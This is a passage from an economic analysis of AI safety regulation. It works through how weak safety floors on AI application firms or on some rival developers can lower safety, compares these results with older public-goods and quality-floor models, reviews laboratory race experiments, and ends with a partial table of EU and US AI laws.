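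The firms don't reach this outcome on their own because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. Suppose the generalist promises to build 0.5 and the specialist promises to add 0.5. Once the generalist has built its part, the specialist does better by adding only 0.25. The specialist then earns 0.3125 instead of 0.25, and the generalist earns 0.125. Expecting this, the generalist builds only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both people would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The floors act as a commitment device because each firm can invest knowing that the law requires the other to do its part.

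Mild rules can help both firms. Floors of 0.3 and 0.6, slightly above what the firms do anyway, raise each firm's profit to 0.21. Profits peak with floors of 0.5 and 1. Floors of 0.75 and 1.5 triple safety but bring profits back down to 0.1875, their level with no rule, and anything stricter leaves the firms worse off than no rule would. Under the general theorem, setting both floors slightly above the unregulated levels helps both firms, provided that improving safety or performance doesn't make the other much cheaper or much more expensive to improve. If improving one makes the other much cheaper, the market may already give the firms enough reason to invest in both.

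In the one-attribute example, a strict floor on the specialist alone also raises safety, and a floor of 1 gives the same final safety as the pair of floors. But the generalist then builds only 0.29 and the specialist makes no profit, so adding a floor for the generalist mainly changes who pays. It also lowers the combined cost from 0.59 to 0.50 by splitting the work evenly between the firms.

Weak floors on both firms can still backfire. If the generalist must build at least 0.10 and the specialist must deliver at least 0.49, the generalist builds 0.10 and safety is 0.49. A regulator could prevent this by raising the generalist's floor to 0.24, just below the 0.25 it usually builds. Dropping to that floor would save the generalist so little that it prefers to keep building 0.25.

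A safety floor on the generalist alone never backfires, because the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. If the floor is 0.30, final safety rises to 0.55. The generalist's profit falls slightly, to 0.185, and the specialist's rises to 0.2125.

### What the result depends on

Without a rule, the firms invest in safety only because buyers pay more for a safer product. If buyers paid a tenth as much for safety, unregulated safety would be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and only floors between 0.0375 and 0.05 would lower it, so almost any floor a regulator would bother to write would raise safety. Backfiring is therefore a bigger concern for risks that customers notice, such as a chatbot that insults them, than for risks to strangers, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid. Governments have the strongest reason to regulate risks to strangers, and the result is weakest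 as an argument against floors for those risks.

In the model, the specialist always meets the floor or leaves the market. Imperfect enforcement makes the harm larger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the specialist will ignore the floor of 0.49, and the generalist can't tell in advance whether it will. The generalist then builds 0.125, half its usual amount. Safety is 0.49 if the specialist complies but only 0.375 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.43. The generalist would cut its safety work unless it thought there was at least a 92% chance that the specialist would ignore the rule.

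A safety floor on one product can also make unregulated products less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove their results for one specialist, and they illustrate a case with three specialists under a common floor, where safety falls in all three uses. Suppose we add two specialists to the worked example and the law sets a floor of 0.90 for the medical product only. The generalist now receives half of the revenue from three products, so with no rule it builds a safety level of 0.75, and all three products reach 1. With the floor, the generalist cuts its safety level to 0.50, the medical product falls to 0.90, and the two unregulated products fall to 0.75.

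Even a strict medical floor of 1.20 has this effect. The medical product becomes safer, but the generalist again cuts its safety to 0.50 because extra safety no longer earns it anything from the medical product. The other two products fall to 0.75, and the average of the three drops from 1 to 0.90. The proof that strict floors can't backfire covers only the regulated product, not other products built on the same model. This is perhaps the most worrying version for AI, where a few general-purpose models serve many uses. The effect would be weaker if the generalist could make a separate version of its model for each use.

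The model assumes that a unit of safety has the same value whichever firm adds it, but Laufer notes in his article that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the general-purpose model. If safety costs the specialist four times as much as it costs the generalist, unregulated safety is 0.31 and every floor between 0.19 and 0.31 lowers safety. The drop can be almost 40%, compared with 25% when the costs are equal. The generalist still passes on as much work as the specialist can bear.

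The rule doesn't backfire if the specialist can't make up for any of the generalist's neglect. The generalist then has to build in the required safety itself or lose the sale, so a minimum standard for the specialist works like one for the generalist. If only retraining the original AI model can fix a weakness, a rule on the specialist may work better than the economic model predicts, as long as inspectors can detect the weakness.

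In the model, the firms share revenue in a fixed proportion and have no other agreement, including about safety. Under the floor of 0.49, the generalist gains 0.058 when it stops investing in safety, but the specialist loses more, 0.183. Both would be better off if the specialist paid the generalist 0.10 to keep providing 0.25 of safety. A contract requiring the general-purpose model to pass certain safety tests would have the same effect.

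Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that simple revenue sharing leaves possible gains unused, and they leave other contracts to later work. I think this is the most important gap in the argument. Whether firms can capture those gains with other contracts depends on whether a specialist can check how much safety work went into a model it didn't train. A specialist that can only test the model from outside may not notice a cut in that work until its own customers do.

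**A floor below current practice.** Regulators may set a floor just below the unregulated safety level because they don't know that level, or because one floor covers many uses in which it differs. A floor of 0.45 raises safety in a market where firms would choose 0.30 and may lower it in a market where they would choose 0.50. A legislature might also deliberately set the floor at what good firms already do to avoid objections. In the example, a floor of exactly 0.5 leaves safety unchanged but moves all the work and cost to the specialist. A floor could also become weak if buyers started to pay more for safety after the law passed.

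### What Laufer and colleagues claim, and how the press reported it

Laufer and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that the backfiring effect "persists across a wide range of settings", but these settings are different costs, revenue shares and bargaining methods within one kind of model. In the 2026 version, they more cautiously describe the findings as existence results, which show what can happen. Nobody has fitted the illustrative numbers to real firms or laws, and Laufer and colleagues ask for observations of actual regulation to test and improve the model. They also leave open how competition among specialists or among generalists would change the outcome. In his article, Laufer adds that the model doesn't show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or some other instrument.

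Some press coverage left out most of this caution. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, turns a possibility into a general rule, though her first sentence says that weak rules "may" backfire. She also reports that rules need to be strict and to cover the companies that develop AI models. That fits the policy Laufer recommends, but in the model either change can be enough to make the regulated product safer. A strict floor on the specialist alone raises safety, and so does any floor on the generalist alone that requires more than the generalist already does.

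The Russian article *Слабые правила безопасности ИИ делают продукты опаснее полного отсутствия правил* (2026) says the researchers proved that weak rules aimed only at application makers create riskier products than no regulation. Its subheading attributes the finding to a mathematical model, but only near the end does the article say that the conclusions are theoretical and don't measure what particular AI companies do. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* says in its title only that weak rules can have this effect.

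In the worked example, a safety floor on the specialist lowers safety only if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Lower floors have no effect, and higher ones raise safety as long as the product stays on the market. Even a floor in the harmful range does no harm if the generalist has to keep up its previous safety effort.

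## How the AI result relates to older economic models

In their 2025 paper, Laufer and colleagues cite no work on quality floors. They build on earlier "fine-tuning games" between a generalist and a specialist, which had no regulator. Their result has parallels in older economics, although Ronnen, Valletti and Garella all studied firms that sell competing products. Garella's model also includes a floor that every product already meets, and economists who study shared goods have long known that one contributor may cut back when another has to give more.

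| | Ronnen and Valletti | Garella's brand-loyalty model | Garella's research model | Laufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms are | rivals | rivals | rivals | partners |
| Who moves first | both choose quality together | both choose quality together | the leader does research, then both choose quality | the generalist, then the specialist |
| Whom the floor binds | the low-quality firm | the weaker firm | nobody, until the leader improves | nobody, until the generalist cuts back |
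| Weak or binding floor | binding | binding | weak | weak |
| What falls | welfare, under quantity competition | quality of the best product | the leader's research | safety of the finished product |

In the three older models, the law applies to every product on sale, even if it binds only one firm, whereas the harmful minimum standard in the AI model applies only to the specialist.

### Partners instead of rivals

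In the older models, a minimum standard affects the better firm by improving its rival, which then takes some of its customers or forces it to charge less. The generalist, by contrast, earns more when the specialist makes the finished product safer.

If the generalist and the specialist merged in the previous section's worked example, the combined company would keep the whole revenue and raise safety to 1, with each team doing half the work. A floor of 0.49 would then change nothing. The AI result therefore depends on two owners each pursuing their own profit, but not on competition between them. Their conflict is over who pays for safety, so the result is not the duopoly effect in a new setting.

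The two kinds of model also predict different lobbying. In Garella's market, the weaker firm gains from a weak floor, whereas in the AI example the firm subject to the floor loses and the other firm gains. This suggests that model developers would welcome a weak rule on application firms, and that application firms would oppose it. Laufer and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation for why developers sometimes call for regulation, which is that each firm wants the law to hold its partner to a promise. That explanation fits a developer who asks for rules on both firms better than one who asks for rules only on its customers.

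### Garella's floor and the AI floor

Among the quality-floor models, Garella's research model is the closest to the AI result. In both, the floor binds no firm when it takes effect, but it matters because it would bind if another firm did research, in Garella's market, or cut safety work, in the AI supply chain. In both cases that other firm then invests less.

The mechanisms work in opposite directions, though. In Garella's model, the weaker firm would normally retreat when the leader improves, which would reward the leader's investment, but the floor prevents that retreat. In the AI model, the specialist normally adds the same amount whatever the generalist builds. The floor changes this, so that once the generalist is below 0.24, the specialist adds 0.10 more for every 0.10 the generalist leaves out. This response makes the generalist's investment unnecessary.

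This difference matters for the obvious remedy of a stricter floor. A strict enough floor makes the AI product safer, but in Garella's market it makes the leader's product worse. If the floor in the example with three research programmes rises from 0.111 to 0.30, even the smallest programme would add only 0.007 to the leader's profit and cost 0.010. The leader therefore does no research, and its quality is 0.35 instead of 0.523, although the worst product improves from 0.111 to 0.30. A regulator who knew only the AI result and tightened the floor in a market like Garella's would discourage the leader's research further.

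The loss in the AI result is also easier to detect, because tests before and after the rule could reveal a drop in the safety of an AI product already on sale. In Garella's model, the loss is a better product that the leader never makes, which such tests would miss.

### Giving to a shared good

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everybody, no matter who pays for it, such as a flood wall. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, share a private road. Each has $60 to divide between personal spending and repairs, and each wants to maximize their personal spending multiplied by the total spent on repairs. Ann's best contribution is then half of what is left after subtracting Ben's contribution from her $60, and the same rule applies to Ben. Each gives $20, so the road gets $40.

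Now suppose the government takes $6 from Ann and gives it to Ben. Ann gives $14, Ben gives $26, and the road still gets $40. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proves that this holds for any number of givers, even if their tastes differ. Each person's gift changes by the amount of income they gained or lost, so their personal spending stays the same too.

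Government spending doesn't raise the total spent on the road either. If the government takes $6 each from Ann and Ben and spends the $12 on the road, they each give $6 less. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) derive this one-for-one displacement and show that subsidising gifts out of the same taxes also leaves the total unchanged.

The total stays at $40 because the givers adjust their giving to keep it there. If the road got only $39, both neighbours would value another dollar of repairs more than another dollar of personal spending, and one of them would pay it. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe this as people finding it best to undo what the government has done.

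Warr's result holds only if everybody who gains or loses income already gives, nobody loses more income than they gave, and people pay voluntarily for only one such good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers change who gives and so change the total. If the government moves $30 from Ann to Ben, Ann stops giving, Ben gives $45, and the road ends up better. According to the lecture notes, neutrality also fails if people enjoy the act of giving or benefit more from their own gifts than from other people's.

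A minimum contribution works differently from a transfer. If the law requires Ben to give at least $26 of his own $60, Ann cuts her gift to $17, and the total rises to $43. Ben's forced gift displaces only half as much of Ann's as a transfer would, because it makes Ben poorer and leaves Ann's income unchanged. Ann and Ben know everything about each other, and their total never falls under either rule. Barbieri and Malueg found that when people have private information about their own circumstances, displacement can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one. If it is more, the total falls, so a fall is possible in this literature too.

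The table compares the neighbours with the two AI firms. Its last row shows a different kind of AI rule, which requires the specialist to add a certain amount of safety itself, however safe the general-purpose model already is.

| Rule | Ann, or the generalist | Ben, or the specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road: $6 moves from Ann to Ben | 20 → 14 | 20 → 26 | 40 → 40 |
| Road: Ben must give at least 26 | 20 → 17 | 20 → 26 | 40 → 43 |
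| AI: finished product must reach 0.49 | 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| AI: specialist must add at least 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.55 |

In the third row, the specialist adds 0.24 more and the generalist 0.25 less, which leaves safety 0.01 lower. Neither wants to make up the difference. The specialist is already supplying 0.49 alone, and the next unit of safety would earn it 0.50 and cost it 0.98. The generalist would have to build 0.24 before its work affected the finished product. On the road, by contrast, any giver can raise the total by giving one more dollar, and would want to if the total fell.

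The rule in the last row has no harmful effect because the specialist's duty doesn't shrink when the generalist does more. Each unit the generalist builds still raises final safety by one unit, so it builds 0.25 as before. A legislature worried about backfiring could therefore require application firms to do specific safety work, such as their own tests and filters, alongside or instead of a threshold for the finished product. A threshold is attractive to regulators because they can test for it without knowing who did what, but a rule about the specialist's own work may require work that a careful generalist has already made unnecessary.

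### When one party goes first

Ann and Ben choose their gifts at the same time. Hal Varian, one of the three economists who extended Warr's result, also studied what happens if one person gives first. His *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on the combined effort of several parties.

Suppose a cloud company would lose $10 million if a system failed, and its customer would lose $8 million. If they spend *m* million dollars on reliability between them, the chance that the system works is

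*m*/2 − *m*²/16,

for any total up to 4. The cloud company is willing to bring the total up to $3.2 million, at which point the system works 96% of the time. The customer would stop at $3.0 million, or 93.75%. If they choose at the same time, the cloud company pays the whole $3.2 million and the customer pays nothing, since the cloud company's spending already exceeds what the customer would want.

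If the cloud company goes first, it can spend nothing and leave the customer to pay $3.0 million. It would then expect to lose $0.625 million from failures, compared with $3.6 million in spending and expected losses if it paid the $3.2 million itself. It therefore spends nothing, and reliability falls from 96% to 93.75% with no change in the law. Varian shows that when efforts add up, letting one party go first never raises reliability and sometimes lowers it. He recommends that the party with less to gain relative to its costs go first. If the customer went first, it would spend nothing, and the cloud company would bring the system to 96%.

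Of the older models, Varian's is the closest to the AI result. In both, the first party does less because it knows that the second will make up most of the difference. Varian's customer makes up the difference because it has a lot to lose, whereas the specialist does so only because the law requires it. Without a rule, the generalist can't rely on the specialist in this way, but a weak minimum standard makes that possible. This kind of free riding was already known, and the AI result adds that a safety rule can cause it.

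The AI result also depends on the order of moves. If the two firms chose their safety work at the same time, a floor of 0.49 would have no effect. The generalist would take the specialist's contribution as given, so it would gain by building 0.25 whenever the product met the floor, and the specialist would add its usual 0.25. Generalists do normally go first, since a specialist can't adapt a model that doesn't exist yet. But the order is less clear if a generalist keeps updating its model after specialists have built on it, because neither firm can then treat the other's work as finished.

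Varian also studies a "weakest link" system, where efforts don't add up and reliability depends only on the least careful contributor. There, the second party would at most match the first party's effort, so the first has no reason to hold back and hope the second will make up for it. AI safety work probably includes both kinds of effort, and only the kind that adds up gives the generalist a reason to do less.

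### Sharing the return on joint work

Warr's neighbours and Varian's companies each benefit directly from the shared good, whereas the AI firms sell a joint product and divide the money. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of joint production in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Each member of a team bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort earns. Holmström showed that, in general, no way of dividing the whole return among the members makes them all work as hard as would be best for the team.

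In the AI example, each firm would contribute its half of the best joint outcome only if it received the full revenue from every unit it added. The two firms' revenue shares would then have to sum to 2, but they can only sum to 1.

One of Holmström's remedies is to penalize the whole team when the result falls short, with the money going outside the team. A strict floor on the finished product works similarly, since neither firm earns anything if the product can't be sold. Suppose the floor is 1 and the firms choose at the same time. If the specialist adds 0.5, the generalist has to build 0.5 or lose all its revenue, and vice versa, so the best outcome, an even split, is stable. Any other split in which the generalist builds between 0.29 and 0.71 is also stable, because both firms are still willing to take part. If the generalist goes first, it picks the split it likes best and builds 0.29.

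Joint production therefore explains why the firms supply too little safety without a rule and why a strict floor can help them. It doesn't explain why a weak floor lowers safety, which only happens if one firm moves first and the law requires its partner to make up the shortfall.

Liability is another way to give the upstream firm a stake. In Varian's analysis of efforts that add up, the party that can prevent failure most cheaply should pay a fine equal to the others' losses. He derived this for parties that choose at the same time, and the example shows that the order of moves also matters. If the cloud company goes first and owes an $8 million fine to the state after a failure, it still spends nothing, because the customer will still pay $3.0 million to protect itself. If the cloud company instead owes the $8 million to the customer, the customer spends nothing because it no longer loses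 from a failure. With nobody to rely on, the cloud company spends $3.56 million, and the system works 98.8% of the time. Varian warns that generous compensation may lead customers to prefer being harmed, and that one failure may bring many claimants who each want the maximum.

Liability works differently in the AI model because the specialist has to meet its floor whoever pays for accidents. Suppose the generalist had to pay 0.5 for each unit by which the product fell short of some high level of safety. It would build the product to a safety level of 0.50, and safety without regulation would rise to 0.75. The floor of 0.49 would then do no harm, but floors between 0.50 and 0.75 would. Making the generalist liable therefore makes an existing weak floor less likely to do harm, but raises the level a future floor has to reach to improve safety.

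### Have upstream firms relaxed?

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory test of this theory. Groups paid for a shared good, and the researchers unexpectedly moved income between members. As Warr predicted, the total contribution didn't change. Individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts, but smaller adjustments can still cancel out. If Ann cuts her gift by $4 instead of $6 and Ben raises his by $4 instead of $6, the road still gets $40.

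In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) compared pairs who contributed at the same time with pairs who contributed in turn. In one version of the experiment, total contributions were lower when pairs contributed in turn, as Varian's theory predicts. But the contributions were less lopsided than predicted, and those who went first didn't gain the expected advantage.

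In the AI model, a generalist that showed only partial restraint, like the people in this experiment, would not protect the finished product. If it built 0.125 instead of 0.25, the specialist would still add only enough to reach the floor of 0.49. Partial restraint would help if it kept the generalist from dropping below 0.24, and the experiment suggests that some firms might stop there out of fairness or fear of a partner's reaction. But companies with lawyers and accountants may show less restraint than people in a laboratory.

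The industries in the earlier sections can't show whether suppliers cut their safety work when a rule falls on the seller. Researchers who studied nurseries, nursing homes, appliances and medical devices measured the firms that faced the rule, not their suppliers. The shadow banks that grew when bank rules tightened competed with the banks. Laufer and colleagues don't cite a case of a supplier cutting its safety work for this reason, so their result remains a prediction about how firms would behave.

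Food safety rules would be a natural place to test the AI model. Suppose a law limits bacteria in cheese but not in milk, and most cheese already falls slightly within the limit. The AI model predicts that some dairies will clean less, cheesemakers will treat the milk more heavily, and the cheese will end up exactly at the limit. But cheesemakers could also test milk on delivery and refuse dirty batches, which would make dairies cleaner. A study would need bacteria counts for both the milk and the cheese, before and after the law, and the same counts from a region where the law didn't change.

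Counts for the cheese alone could mislead whether the cheese improved or got worse. If the limit were much stricter than existing practice, the cheese would become safer even if every dairy had relaxed, so an improvement would not show that the dairies had kept up their work. If the cheese got worse under a weak limit, the cheesemaker might have treated the legal minimum as a target while the dairies changed nothing. Only the milk counts could distinguish this from the mechanism in the AI model.

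## Safety floors among rival AI developers

In a supply chain, a weak floor does harm because one partner leaves safety work to the other. Developers of general-purpose AI models also compete with each other, and one that spends longer on safety may lose the market. The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It has no regulator, but its formulas can be used to work out how a safety floor would affect the race. A floor on every team makes the winner safer, while a floor on the leading team alone can let a more reckless rival win.

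### A race to build the first powerful AI

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so when e is 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster.

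Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. With n teams, the two effects balance at a safety level of

μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take no risks at all.

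Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The follower can then overtake the leader if the leader's safety level is higher than its lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing anything below 0.2. Both teams keep lowering their safety until the leader is at 0.3 and the follower is at zero.

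### A floor on every team, or on one

The results for floors here are new calculations from these formulas, not findings of the paper. The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1.

| Safety floor | On both teams | On the leader only | On the follower only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
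| 0.4 | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 60% | 0% |

If both teams must meet a safety floor of 0.2, the leader raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.5, even though it already exceeded the floor. The follower can no longer threaten to drop to zero, so the leader can set its safety at its lead plus the floor. Averaged over all possible leads, a floor of 0.4 on both teams cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 29%, although a team that just met the floor would cause a disaster 60% of the time.

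A floor of 0.4 on the leader alone has the opposite effect. The leader can't go below 0.4, so the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.1. The rule backfires whenever the floor is between one and two times the leader's lead. With a floor of 0.7, the follower still wins, but it only has to cut its safety to just under 0.4, which is higher than the level the leader would have chosen without a rule.

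Averaged over all possible leads, a safety floor of 0.4 that applies only to the leading team leaves the chance of disaster almost unchanged, at 65%. A law that exempts small or new developers to help them catch up could therefore lose most of its effect if those developers are close enough behind to win.

Partial coverage works much better when nobody knows who is ahead. Without a rule, two teams in this position each choose a safety level of 0.5. If the law requires 0.75 of one team, the other raises its level to about 0.65, because it can now be safer and still have a 59% chance of winning. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 31%, compared with 25% if the floor covers both teams.

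### Can rivals slow down without a law?

Teams in this model choose their safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which may let them restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, so their model has no regulatory floor.

Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does.

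In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms slow capability to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this, the firms race, and permanent joint restraint isn't stable. If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. Between the two values, either can happen.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. At a risk of 7.5% a year, a firm is worth 4.0 years of its current profit if both firms keep pace with safety, and 3.6 years if both race. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but if each expects the other to race, both will race, and the chance of disaster within ten years will be 53%.

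A law that kept both firms' capabilities from getting ahead of safety would rule out the worse outcome and make both firms better off, much as floors on both the generalist and the specialist can. If the risk were only 3% a year, the law would still prevent disasters, but the firms would lose money and have reason to oppose it.

Firms may also hide models they have built. Fudenberg and Koh study a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which a rival can't see it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. In their example, voluntary restraint survives only if the delay is shorter than about two years and eight months. Transparency therefore has different effects in the two papers. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability tempts teams to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other, seeing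 a rival's progress helps to deter cheating.

### What drives the race, and how much

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the motives for racing. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the research share that is best for the labs jointly, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

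A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of the racing lab's threshold, and ignoring the danger to other labs adds 0.005. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition for commercial leadership, because each lab hopes to win customers by being first.

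The contest looks dominant here partly because Gan chose its strength so that labs would put half of their computing power into research, and took the 75% figure from a scenario, not from data. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after labs have been made to count the full danger of their own research closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

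The common rule limits speed rather than setting a safety floor. Gan comes closest to a floor by requiring every lab to spend a given share of its computing power on safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, so the requirement does not backfire. But labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which offsets part of the gain. The model probably exaggerates this response because labs in it earn nothing from serving customers and so leave no computing power for them.

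For the same reason, he expects little slowing from the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### A mandate that raises the price

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published every capability finding at once, because no lab could get ahead. Compulsory openness has a less welcome effect in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which models competition for customers rather than a race to a dangerous technology. The mandate in that model also requires openness, not safety.

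An established developer sells an application firm access to its model, and a rival developer enters in the second period. Openness, such as publishing weights and tools, makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt. It also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later, because the application firm can reuse what it learned from the published material. But the more the application firm uses the first model, the better it gets at adapting that model, which gives it a reason to stay.

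If this learning is strong, the established developer charges a low fee at first to build up use, and limits its openness just enough to keep the customer. A law requiring full openness makes the rival so attractive that the established developer can't keep the customer at any fee. It then no longer gains from a low initial fee, so it raises that fee. The table applies the formulas to Xu and colleagues' illustrative parameter values, with a learning strength of 0.26.

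| | No mandate | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Openness in the first period | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Fee per use in the first period | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Quality of the application, first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Quality of the application, second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Welfare over both periods | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The mandate raises openness as intended, so it does not backfire in the strict sense. But welfare falls, and the application is much worse in the first period because its maker keeps less of the revenue from improving it.

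With these values, the mandate lowers welfare only when learning strength is between 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model covers. It raises welfare between 0.192 and 0.257 and changes nothing below that, since the developer would choose full openness anyway. Xu and colleagues add that the loss can disappear if the application firm can take its experience to a rival's model.

### People in a laboratory race

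Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points.

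The winner could still lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if it had done so in every round.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. Participants had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round.

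The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe development, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in a version of the model that omits the participant's first move. After a round in which both players chose unsafe development, the estimates are in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, which does not distinguish between these situations, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because the only way to get ahead in this game is to choose unsafe development more often than the rival.

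Participants who were behind also had a financial reason to choose unsafe development. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a company that finishes behind never faces the draw that can wipe out its earnings. A participant sure to finish behind therefore earns 1.4 more points a round from unsafe development without risking those earnings. Pham and colleagues also ran the game with AI language models as players and found no common response to being behind. Some models changed their choices when the same rules were presented in a different format.

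The experiment shows that people can end up matching a rival's risks, even when they bear most of the risk themselves. It can't show how far companies do the same, because companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and a careless company can also harm its rivals and the public. No group faced a safety floor, so the experiment doesn't test whether one would have stopped the imitation.

### When some developers are exempt

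If rivals copy each other's risks, a floor that covers all of them should help both by limiting each developer and by removing the bad example. Exempting one developer can remove more of the benefit than that developer's share. The table shows how, using another new calculation based on the model of voluntary restraint. It again uses the two firms facing a 7.5% yearly risk, with values in years of current profit.

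| | First firm's value | Second firm's value | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep pace with safety | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Both race | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.5% |
| Law holds back the first, second races | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.5% |

Suppose both firms voluntarily keep pace with safety. Neither races, because the other would race in return, leaving each firm worth 3.6. Then a law requires the first firm to keep doing what it already does, and exempts the second. The first firm can no longer retaliate, so the second races and is worth 4.4. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 7.5% a year.

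This weak rule backfires among rivals because it guarantees that the covered firm won't respond to a rival's neglect by cutting its own safety. In the supply chain, the problem is that the floor guarantees the specialist will make up for the generalist's neglect. The remedy is also different. Making the rule stricter for the covered firm doesn't restore the threat of cutting safety in return, but extending the rule to the second firm makes that threat unnecessary. If the risk were above 10% a year, the second firm would keep pace on safety even without the threat.

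Gan gets a milder result when a single lab slows down while its two rivals remain free. When that lab cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, partly because the lab has dropped out of contention for the prize. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when the same rule binds all three. But for a small slowdown, the rivals follow only if the prize for leading is worth more than three times what a lab is worth without it. With five labs, the prize has to be worth more than fifteen times as much, and otherwise the free labs speed up.

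A common floor is most useful when every developer would rather go slower but none will slow down first. A floor that covers only some developers is most dangerous when an exempt rival is close behind, or when fear of a covered firm's response had kept the rival careful. It does less damage when the exempt firms are far from the frontier. But a regulator who relies on that gap has to keep checking it, because the rule itself gives the exempt firms a chance to catch up, much as stricter rules for banks helped shadow banks take over part of their lending.

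## Whom current AI laws bind

Laufer and colleagues' harmful case requires a weak safety floor that binds only application firms and a model maker that can cut its own safety effort in response. None of the main AI laws that the EU and American states had passed by early December 2026 clearly combines all these conditions. American states have put their heaviest safety duties on the companies that train the largest models, and the EU's duties on model makers took effect more than two years before its main duties on application firms will. But the duties on model makers mostly concern catastrophes. For everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, application firms often have much heavier legal duties than model makers, and a few rules come fairly close to the harmful case.

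| Law | Whom it mainly binds | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | model makers | documentation; risk testing for the largest models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | application firms | risk management, accuracy, human oversight | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | developers of the largest models | published safety framework, incident reports in 15 days | January 2026 |
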